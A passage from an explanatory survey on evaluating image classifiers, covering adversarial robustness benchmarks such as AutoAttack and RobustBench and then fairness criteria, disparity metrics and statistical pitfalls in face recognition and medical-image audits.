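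Another common budget limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10 this limit is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255 would give a total of about 1.74, so the 0.5 limit allows much less total change, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

### Searching for failures

Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Testers instead attack the model, usually with full knowledge of its parameters. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would increase the model's loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. It then moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

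If an attack finds a change to an image that makes the model mislabel it, the model has certainly failed on that image. If the attack finds none, the image counts as robust, although a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the documentation for *robustbench*, a leaderboard project, gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model labelled 92% of them correctly before any attack. Its accuracy fell to 58% under simple PGD, 54% under an improved version, and 52% after a second improved attack was run on the images that had survived.

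### How early defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted for 2018. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence hid the directions an attack needs without making the model's answers much more stable. For example, if a defence rounds every colour value before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by rounding when running the model but ignoring the rounding when calculating the direction. Against defences that alter images at random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the direction over many random alterations.

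The attacks in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" completely defeated six of the seven defences that obfuscated gradients and partly defeated the other. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% under a smaller perturbation budget.

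Because a single successful attack is enough to defeat a defence, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. To help defenders check their defences, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One sign is that an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails, when it should always succeed because it could replace the whole picture. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that their absence doesn't prove robustness, because some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the usual signs.

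### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness scores to weaknesses in the attacks. One is PGD's fixed step size. Another arises when a model is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Dividing such a model's raw outputs by a constant doesn't change its predicted labels, but it made PGD far more effective against one CIFAR-10 model.

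AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to adjust. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the classifier's outputs. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hiding gradients does not protect against it.

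Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. A version that used slightly more computation gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that eight lost more than 30 points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

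RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every entry at the same perturbation budget. It excludes models that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop before making a prediction, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. These exclusions could rule out a good defence, but they make the remaining scores easier to compare.

AutoAttack can still miss failures. The RobustBench leaderboard also lists the lowest score anyone has found for each model, which is sometimes much lower than the AutoAttack score. On its CIFAR-10 table, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added altered images made for the model it was based on.

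The table gives the leading scores, with CIFAR-10 figures as of April 2026. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes, and its leader appears on a separate RobustBench page. *MIMIR* (2023) introduced the method used to train the ImageNet leader.

| Test set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
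| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-70-16) | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader (MIMIR, Swin-L) | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52 | 0.00 |

Robust accuracy also counts as errors the images that the model gets wrong before any attack. The known attacks themselves turn a right answer into a wrong one on about 20% of CIFAR-10 images for the leading model, and on about 19% of ImageNet images.

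The leaderboard changes slowly. Its newest model dates from 2024, as *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes. The leaderboard also lacks the best published result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

Certification produces a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks produce an upper bound. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks whose scores can never change by more than the image does. If such a network's top score leads the next by more than twice the budget, the predicted class provably cannot change under any allowed change to the image. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, its developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and attacks showed that it is at most 32.64%. These bounds are unusually close,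 but the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues leave certified bounds out of their ranking because these bounds often fall far below a model's real robustness, especially when its developers did not train it for certification.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Most of the leading models use adversarial training, which builds the attack into the learning process. At each step, a program attacks the current model to find harmful versions of the training images, then adjusts the model to label those versions correctly. In the notation of Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, it looks for the internal values $\theta$ that achieve

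$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. Running an attack at every step makes training slower, and the method may need more data. It can also help some classes more than others, as the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) notes.

Bunzel estimated how much clean accuracy robust models lose by comparing RobustBench's models with published figures for ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The models were trained with different recipes, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. Still, this comparison is a better guide to the loss than the ImageNet rows above, where the top robust model is more accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50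 partly because it is a much larger network.

### Whether robustness and accuracy conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They invented a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each a random number whose average is shifted very slightly towards the correct label.

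Each of the 10,000 weak features is nearly useless alone with a shift of 0.03, but their average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 reverses that shift, making the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

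In this task, high clean accuracy limits robust accuracy. To score above 95% on clean data, a classifier must follow the weak features in many of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. The attacker makes the weak features disagree with a correct strong feature, and the classifier cannot tell these cases from those where the strong feature is wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ (where $\delta$ is now the clean error rate) has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. This limit is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%, regardless of the amount of training data.

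Their experiments with real images partly support this explanation. Adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when the full training sets were used.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes do not overlap as the invented ones do. In CIFAR-10's training set, any two images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 (about 54 of the 255 steps) in some colour value, so an attacker who can change each value by 8 steps cannot turn one of these images into one from another class. A rule that assigns every image to the class with the nearest possible image would therefore be both accurate and robust, if the classes are as well separated in general as they are in the data.

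This proves that a good classifier could exist, but not that anyone can train it. The rule requires knowing every possible image of each class. Also, almost any two photographs will differ by 54 steps somewhere. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, partly because robust models did much better on their training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap.

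Later results partly support the reply. On RobustBench, a combination of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is slightly above the ordinary model's 94.78%, though the combination is larger and used 50 million extra synthetic images. It is still more than four points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison. Current methods do seem to lose clean accuracy when they gain robustness, but the evidence that all image classifiers must do so is weak.

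### Worst-case scores when nobody attacks

Some classifiers face attackers, such as content filters that people try to get banned pictures past. But for a wildlife camera, the worst possible pattern of pixel changes will almost never occur by chance. A low robustness score still shows that the model relies on fragile features, which might also fail under ordinary changes. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained models respond to image features that make more sense to people, which suggests that robustness brings a model closer to human vision.

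Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) limit that claim in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked sixty people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to separate it from another. The average has to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two models must agree with each choice, so the results from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures are better evidence. Those models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

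The usual limit on pixel changes may be the wrong one even for security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons should offer at least one convincing real example of where those rules apply. Such an example is hard to find for tiny pixel changes. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it or cover part of it, and nobody will compare the result with the original.

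Croce and colleagues accept that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that fails against changes within 8/255 will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, but it may have other weaknesses even if it passes. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

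Natural damage to an image can also exceed the perturbation budget. In the documentation that Ecosyste.ms copied, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 74.4% of images correctly in the heaviest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across the CIFAR-10 corruptions, but the adversarial ranking alone would badly mislead a developer choosing a classifier for a foggy road.

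## What it means for a classifier to treat groups equally

Even a classifier that resists noise and deliberate attacks can make most of its mistakes on one group of people. To check for this, an auditor needs a fairness criterion, which specifies the quantity that must be equal across groups. Several reasonable criteria exist, but they usually conflict when the condition the classifier detects is more common in one group than another. Auditors can also summarize unequal results as a single number in several ways, which can rank two systems in opposite orders. The international standard for testing face recognition and other biometric systems therefore calls for results by group and does not prescribe a single score.

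### Four criteria for one skin-lesion classifier

Suppose a hospital tests a program that flags possible cancers in photographs of skin lesions. The test includes 1,000 lesions from patients with lighter skin, 500 of them cancerous, and 1,000 from patients with darker skin, 200 of them cancerous.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
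| Accuracy | 80% | 92% |
| Share of all lesions flagged | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate (share of cancers missed) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (share of harmless lesions flagged) | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value (share of flags that are right) | 80% | 80% |

In the definitions below, $Y$ is 1 for a cancer and 0 for a harmless lesion, $\hat Y$ is 1 if the program flags the lesion, and $G$ is the patient's group.

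Equal accuracy requires $\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g)$ to be the same for every group $g$. It is the easiest criterion to explain, and audits of image classifiers often use it to find people who get a less reliable product. In this test, accuracy differs by 12 points between the two groups. Part of that gap arises because the groups have different shares of cancerous lesions. If half of the lesions in each group were cancerous, the gap would shrink to 7.5 points. Equal accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless biopsy.

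Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in each group, $\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=1\mid G=g)$. It measures unequal access to something valuable, such as a job interview. Its supporters often distrust the recorded labels, because past discrimination may have shaped who counts as a good employee. US employment guidelines use a loose version, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. The criterion is a poor fit for the hospital, because to flag half of the lesions on darker skin as well, the program would have to flag at least 300 harmless ones.

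Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equalised odds in 2016. It requires a classifier to flag the same proportion of cancers in every group, and the same proportion of harmless lesions. Formally, $\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=g)$ must be the same for every group $g$, both for cancers ($y=1$) and for harmless lesions ($y=0$). The program meets the requirement for cancers, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, but fails the one for harmless lesions.

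A dermatologist reading the results may care more about how likely a flagged lesion is to be cancerous. Equal predictive value requires this probability, $\mathbb{P}(Y=1\mid\hat Y=1,\,G=g)$, to be the same in every group, so that a flag justifies the same response whoever the patient is. The program meets this criterion. But among the lesions it doesn't flag, one in five is cancerous in patients with lighter skin and one in 20 in those with darker skin. Some definitions therefore require predictive values to be equal across groups for both flagged and unflagged lesions.

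*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) uses broader statistical names for three of these ideas. Independence means the output is unrelated to the group, as in demographic parity. Separation means the output is unrelated to the group once the true answer is known, as in equalised odds. Sufficiency means the true answer is unrelated to the group once the output is known, which is the idea behind equal predictive value.

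### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerned COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. As Howard and colleagues recount, one study found that COMPAS misclassified African-American people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. COMPAS's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 paper *Fair prediction with disparate impact* showed how both statements could be true.

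The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of lesions in a group that are cancerous. Among $N$ lesions, the program correctly flags

$$TP = pN(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

cancers, where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, so the number of false flags is

$$FP = TP\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

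Dividing this by the number of harmless lesions, $(1-p)N$, gives the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, and only the base rate can make the false positive rates differ. In the hospital's test, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups. A base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and a base rate of 20% gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%.

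The hospital can choose which quantity stays unequal. The table shows what happens if the hospital makes two of the quantities equal, assuming someone could build a program with these error rates.

| What the hospital makes equal | What remains unequal | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at 80%, missed cancers at 20% | False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| False positives at 20%, missed cancers at 20% | PPV | 80% | 50% |
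| PPV at 80%, false positives at 5% | Missed cancers | 80% | 20% |

Hardly anyone would choose the last row, which misses 400 of the 500 cancers on lighter skin. Choosing between the first two is harder. In the first row, false alarms are more common for patients with lighter skin, while in the second, half of the flags for patients with darker skin are wrong.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for programs that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They required the probabilities to be right on average within each group. They also required the average probability to be the same in both groups for people with the condition, and the same in both groups for people without it. All three requirements can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

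### What the result assumes

The arithmetic applies to any program or person that makes imperfect decisions about groups with different base rates. If the base rates are equal, a classifier can satisfy both equalised odds and equal predictive value. A perfect classifier satisfies both whatever the base rates. The formula requires that the program catch at least some cancers, since PPV would otherwise be zero or undefined.

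The proof rules out exact equality, but the error rates can still be close. With base rates of 21% and 20%, the same PPV and FNR give false positive rates of about 5.3% and 5.0%, a gap of only about 0.3 percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result, which shows that the requirements can all nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

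An auditor also chooses which patients enter the test. If the hospital selected 500 cancers and 500 harmless lesions from each group, the test would not show the conflict, but it would still occur in the clinic. Face matching tests largely avoid this issue by reporting two rates that do not depend on the base rate. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of image pairs showing different people that a system wrongly matches, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs showing the same person that it fails to match. Both depend on the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system counts a pair as a match.

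Howard and colleagues argue that separation and sufficiency don't suit face recognition, because testers can rarely establish how similar two faces are without using the algorithm. That seems too strong when testers know who is in each picture. Equalised odds then means that the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) are each equal across groups.

A deeper problem is that every criterion except demographic parity depends on the recorded labels. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs instead of their medical need. Less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. A closer measure of need would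 have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The hospital's classifier could fail in the same way if its labels came from doctors who miss more cancers on darker skin. It would score well by copying their mistakes, and comparing error rates against those labels would not reveal the problem. Biopsy results would be better labels, but they exist only for lesions that a doctor thought worth a biopsy.

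### Four ways to summarise a gap

Once an auditor has chosen an error rate, such as FMR or the share of missed cancers, the result is a list with one value per group. Let $e_1,\dots,e_K$ be the values for $K$ groups and $\bar e$ their ordinary average. Four summaries are common:

$$\text{Difference}=\max_i e_i-\min_i e_i \qquad\quad \text{Ratio}=\frac{\max_i e_i}{\min_i e_i}$$

$$\text{Max/GeoMean}=\frac{\max_i e_i}{\left(\prod_{i=1}^{K}e_i\right)^{1/K}} \qquad\quad \text{Gini}=\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|e_i-e_j|}{2K^2\,\bar e}$$

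Max/GeoMean divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, the $K$-th root of the product of all the rates. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares the average gap between all pairs of groups with the overall average. It is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when one group has all the errors.

These measures can disagree even with two groups. System X has error rates of 0.01% and 0.1%, and system Y has 5% and 8%. Lower values are better in every row.

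| | System X | System Y | Fairer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.09 points | 3 points | X |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.6 | Y |
| Max/GeoMean | 3.16 | 1.26 | Y |
| Gini | 0.82 | 0.23 | Y |

Among 100,000 people in each of two groups, classifier X makes 10 errors in one group and 100 in the other, while classifier Y makes 5,000 and 8,000. Everyone would be safer with X, because even its worse-served group has a fiftieth of the error rate of Y's better-served group. A buyer who compared only the ratio between the two groups' error rates would choose Y. The ratio is still useful because it shows that ten of every 11 of X's errors fall on the same group, which matters if each error is a wrongful arrest. A buyer who looked only at the difference between the error rates would miss that imbalance.

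The number of badly served groups also matters. In the next table, the first system has one group with a 10% error rate and the second has four.

| Error rates in five groups (%) | Difference | Ratio | Max/GeoMean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 | 9 points | 10 | 6.3 | 0.64 |
| 1, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9 points | 10 | 1.6 | 0.22 |

The difference and the ratio don't depend on the groups in the middle, so they are the same for both systems. Max/GeoMean and Gini differ between the systems, but both make the second look much fairer, even though three groups fare worse under it and none fares better. They measure how far one group stands out from the rest, not how many people the system serves badly.

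Face recognition adds another difficulty, because a single score has to combine the false match rate (FMR) with the false non-match rate (FNMR). The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, takes the largest difference between groups in each rate and subtracts a weighted average of the two differences from 1, so 1 is the best score. Suppose FMR is 0.001% in one group and 0.1% in another, and FNMR is 1% and 2%. With equal weights, the score is 0.9945. If both groups had the same FMR, it would be 0.9950, so the hundredfold gap in FMR lowers the score by only about 0.0005.

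Scientists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed the Inequity Rate, which instead multiplies ratios of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. In the same example it is 14.1, and it would be 1.4 without the gap in false matches. But it has no upper limit and is undefined when a group has no errors, because the formula then divides by zero.

Howard and colleagues applied both scores to 126 face recognition algorithms and found them hard to interpret. They proposed that a good measure should weigh the two error rates intuitively, have recognisable reference points, and work when a group has no errors. Their own measure, GARBE, builds on the Gini coefficient, which can be calculated as long as at least one group has errors.

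Even the Gini coefficient comes in more than one version. Howard and colleagues include the factor $K/(K-1)$, which corrects for a small number of groups. *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions* (Solano, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) omits it. With two groups, leaving out the factor halves the score, so system X would get 0.41 instead of 0.82.

### What NIST and ISO recommend

NIST runs the largest public tests of face recognition. In July 2022 it published a draft of Interagency Report 8429, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, which compares ways of expressing a gap between groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST added two criteria to the three from Howard and colleagues, found that no measure was ideal, and named Max/GeoMean as the leading candidate. The draft also discussed the problem with systems X and Y, where an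 algorithm with almost no errors can look worse than one that is less accurate for everybody.

NIST has not since settled on one measure. Its results page, *FRTE Demographics*, lists each algorithm's best and worst rates, the ratio between them, the worst rate divided by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. The underlying rates are the most useful part, because a reader can see from them whether a ratio of 10 means 0.1% against 0.01% or 50% against 5%.

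The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 takes a similar approach. For two groups, ISO (2024) covers the difference and the ratio between their rates. For more than two, it covers the worst rate relative to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. Formulas that combine several measures appear only in an informative annex. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that the standard specifies reporting differences and ratios by group but prescribes no single fairness score.

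The standard also covers uncertainty, sample size, the intended application and how evaluators manage the threshold. It excludes the causes of a gap and programs that estimate gender, age or emotion, so it doesn't apply to many of the face classifiers that researchers have audited, or to classifiers of skin lesions. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10* lists a new project on the standard that began in January 2025.

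The choice of threshold can completely hide a gap between groups. Researchers often give each ethnic group the threshold that maximises its own accuracy and then compare the accuracies, a practice that Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. A passport gate normally uses one threshold for everybody. If strangers' faces get higher similarity scores in one group, that group has more false matches at the gate, but a separate threshold removes the excess from the published result. Linghu and colleagues report such figures only for comparison with earlier work. Their main results follow the ISO standard and use one threshold for all groups.

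### Studies of disagreement among metrics

*When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* (2026), by the testing company Fime and academic partners, examines how often fairness measures disagree in practice. It compares 19 fairness metrics under varied conditions. Its main conclusion is that the right metric depends on the type of bias under investigation, and it offers a framework for choosing one. Sanon (2026) reported on the research in October in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*.

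The other work proposes a number for the amount of disagreement. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, calculates a Fairness Disagreement Index from $N$ metrics:

$$\mathrm{FDI}=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\tfrac12 D_{ij}+\tfrac12 R_{ij}\Big)$$

For each pair of metrics, $D_{ij}$ is the average gap between their values for the same group, after rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1. $R_{ij}$ is the average gap between each group's ranks under the two metrics. An index of 0 means perfect agreement. Two face recognition models had indices between 0.99 and 1.14, which Alsayed considers substantial disagreement.

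The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, with A to F in one group and S to Z in another. At the one threshold for which the paper lists results by group, the metrics agree completely about the order:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 90% | 5% | 3% |
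| G–L | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| M–R | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| S–Z | 83% | 10% | 6% |

The printed formula gives this table an index of about 0.91, because the best group has the highest accuracy but the lowest error rates, and the formula counts that as a disagreement. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate lowers the index to about 0.02. The published scores come from other thresholds, so this problem may not explain all of them, but it casts doubt on what they mean. The accuracies in the table also can't be right. Overall accuracy must lie between the accuracy on matching pairs and the accuracy on non-matching pairs, so the first group's should be between 95% and 97%.

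Alsayed's observations about the threshold are more plausible. As the threshold rose, the gap between groups in false positives shrank while the gap in false negatives grew. An auditor who looked at only one gap could change the verdict by moving the threshold.

Some researchers avoid thresholds by comparing each group's whole distribution of similarity scores. Solano and colleagues found that an earlier measure of this kind did not consistently detect gaps in accurate systems. Errors occur at the extremes, but the many scores in the middle had more influence on the result. Their alternative compares the extremes and the middle separately, and one version gives the extremes 80% of the weight. This measure uses more of the data than a single error rate does, but it is harder to translate into the number of people a system would wrongly reject.

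### Levelling down

Every measure of a gap between groups improves if results get worse for the better-served group. Suppose another lesion classifier flags 95% of cancers on lighter skin and 80% on darker skin, with a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. The hospital could satisfy equalised odds by randomly ignoring 16% of the flags for lighter skin, then randomly flagging 2% of the lesions left unflagged in that group. The program would then find 80% of cancers in both groups. It would miss 150 more cancers among every 1,000 patients with cancer on lighter skin, and no patient with darker skin would benefit.

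In their 2022 paper *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues tested fairness methods for image classifiers on photographs of faces. The existing methods often reduced the gap between groups by making the classifier worse for every group, with the largest loss in the group it had served best. One reason is that a large network already labels almost all of its training images correctly, whatever the group, so a rule that equalises errors during training has little to correct, while the gap on new images remains. Their own method, which adapts data augmentation to the disadvantaged groups, was the only one they tested that improved accuracy for those groups.

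Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that the usual mathematical definitions encourage this outcome by rewarding equality alone. They propose minimum standards instead, such as finding at least 90% of cancers in every group. The 80% solution would fail that standard, and the only way to meet it would be to improve detection on darker skin.

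Some philosophers who defend equality reply that it has value even when nobody gains, though other values can outweigh it. On that view, the hospital's random changes improve equality but make the overall result much worse. This answers the logical objection but gives the hospital no reason to adopt the changes.

Hardt and colleagues offer a more practical defence. If a company must satisfy equalised odds, poor predictions for one group reduce accuracy for all groups, so the company has a reason to collect better data on the poorly predicted group. The argument has some force for a lender that loses money on bad predictions. It is much weaker for a hospital, where the less accurate predictions would harm patients until the data improved.

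A gap can also close without making detection worse for anyone. If the hospital lowered the threshold for lesions on darker skin, it might find 95% of cancers there too, but with more needless biopsies. This would satisfy equal opportunity but not equalised odds. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer, which can't be determined from a fairness formula.

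Howard and colleagues suggest choosing among existing systems by Pareto efficiency, which discards any system that another beats on both accuracy and fairness. If the Gini coefficient measures fairness, this would keep system Y from the earlier example, because Y has a better Gini score than X. Comparing the systems group by group would discard Y, because both groups have far fewer errors with X.

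### Small groups and unstable ratios

Auditors increasingly examine intersectional groups, such as older women with dark skin, because averages over all women or all dark-skinned people can hide a problem. But these groups soon become small. Suppose a test has 2,000 cancers, divided evenly among 60 groups by two sexes, five age bands and six skin types, so that each group has about 33. If the program misses exactly 5% of cancers in every group in the long run, about 11 groups will have no misses in the test by chance. The worst-to-best ratio of miss rates is then undefined, because the lowest rate is zero. There is also about a three in four chance that at least one group has five or more misses, an apparent miss rate of at least 15%.

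Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, measured this effect by simulation. They gave every person ten attempts and the same underlying false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2.5%, and assigned people to groups at random. They estimated how far a group's measured rate could vary by chance, in percentage points and as a ratio. The table gives their average 95th percentiles for the most variable group.

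| People in the test | Groups | Chance variation in points | Chance variation as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 6 | 3.0 | 290 |
| 1,200 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

With 400 people in six groups, the ratio of error rates between groups can reach the hundreds even when the groups' true error rates are the same. The difference between error rates is much more stable, because dividing by a rate close to zero can make the ratio huge.

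Schuckers and colleagues use the bootstrap to separate real gaps from chance. A computer draws a new sample of people from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculates every group's error rate. It samples people rather than single attempts because one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. It records the largest change in any group's rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of those largest changes gives a margin around the overall error rate, and a group outside the margin probably differs for a reason other than chance. Using the largest change guards against the common mistake of testing each group separately, which at the 5% level would produce an average of about one false alarm in 20 groups even if all the groups were alike.

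The researchers applied the method to a public face recognition model and police photographs of 13,160 people. The overall false non-match rate (FNMR) was 2.96%, with a margin from 2.02% to 3.90%. The rates for white people (5.30%) and women (5.66%) were above this margin. The threshold allowed 10% false matches, far more than a real system would, so the example is more useful for showing how the method works than for describing face recognition in use.

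False match rates need extra care because the same photograph takes part in many comparisons, so one unusual face can produce many false matches. Conti and Clémençon show in *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* that the simple bootstrap is not valid for these rates and that the results need a correction called recentring. Very low error rates also depend on a few images, and Solano and colleagues warn that poor picture quality in those images could be mistaken for demographic bias.

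A margin of error can also make a system look fairer than it is. Schuckers and colleagues treat a system as fair if its groups' error rates are not statistically different. With 400 people in six groups, their stricter margin is about 3.5 points either side of the overall error rate of 2.5%, so a group with a 5% error rate would pass. A developer could therefore pass the test by including too few people. An auditor can prevent this by deciding in advance how large a gap would be unacceptable and recruiting enough people from each group to detect it.

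## Gender Shades and later fairness benchmarks for images of people

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of image classifiers by demographic group, tested three commercial products that label faces as male or female. Women with darker skin made up about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. By August 2018 all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, two of them to below 5%. Products from two companies outside the original audit still mislabelled more than 20% of darker-skinned women. Researchers have since built test sets with more tasks and more detailed labels, and these sometimes give conflicting results.

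### Detecting, classifying and matching faces

Gendered Innovations' *Facial Recognition*, a case study from Stanford, recommends checking face detection, attribute classification and identity matching each for bias. Face detection locates any faces in a picture. Attribute classification labels a face, for example as "female" or "smiling". Identity matching compares a face with other photographs to identify the person.

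Errors in the three tasks have different consequences. If a program doesn't detect a face, it can't classify or match it. Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, told the US Congress that one program had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A wrong gender label might result in an unsuitable advertisement, while a wrong match could lead the police to the wrong person. Gender Shades measured only attribute classification.

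### A test set of parliamentarians

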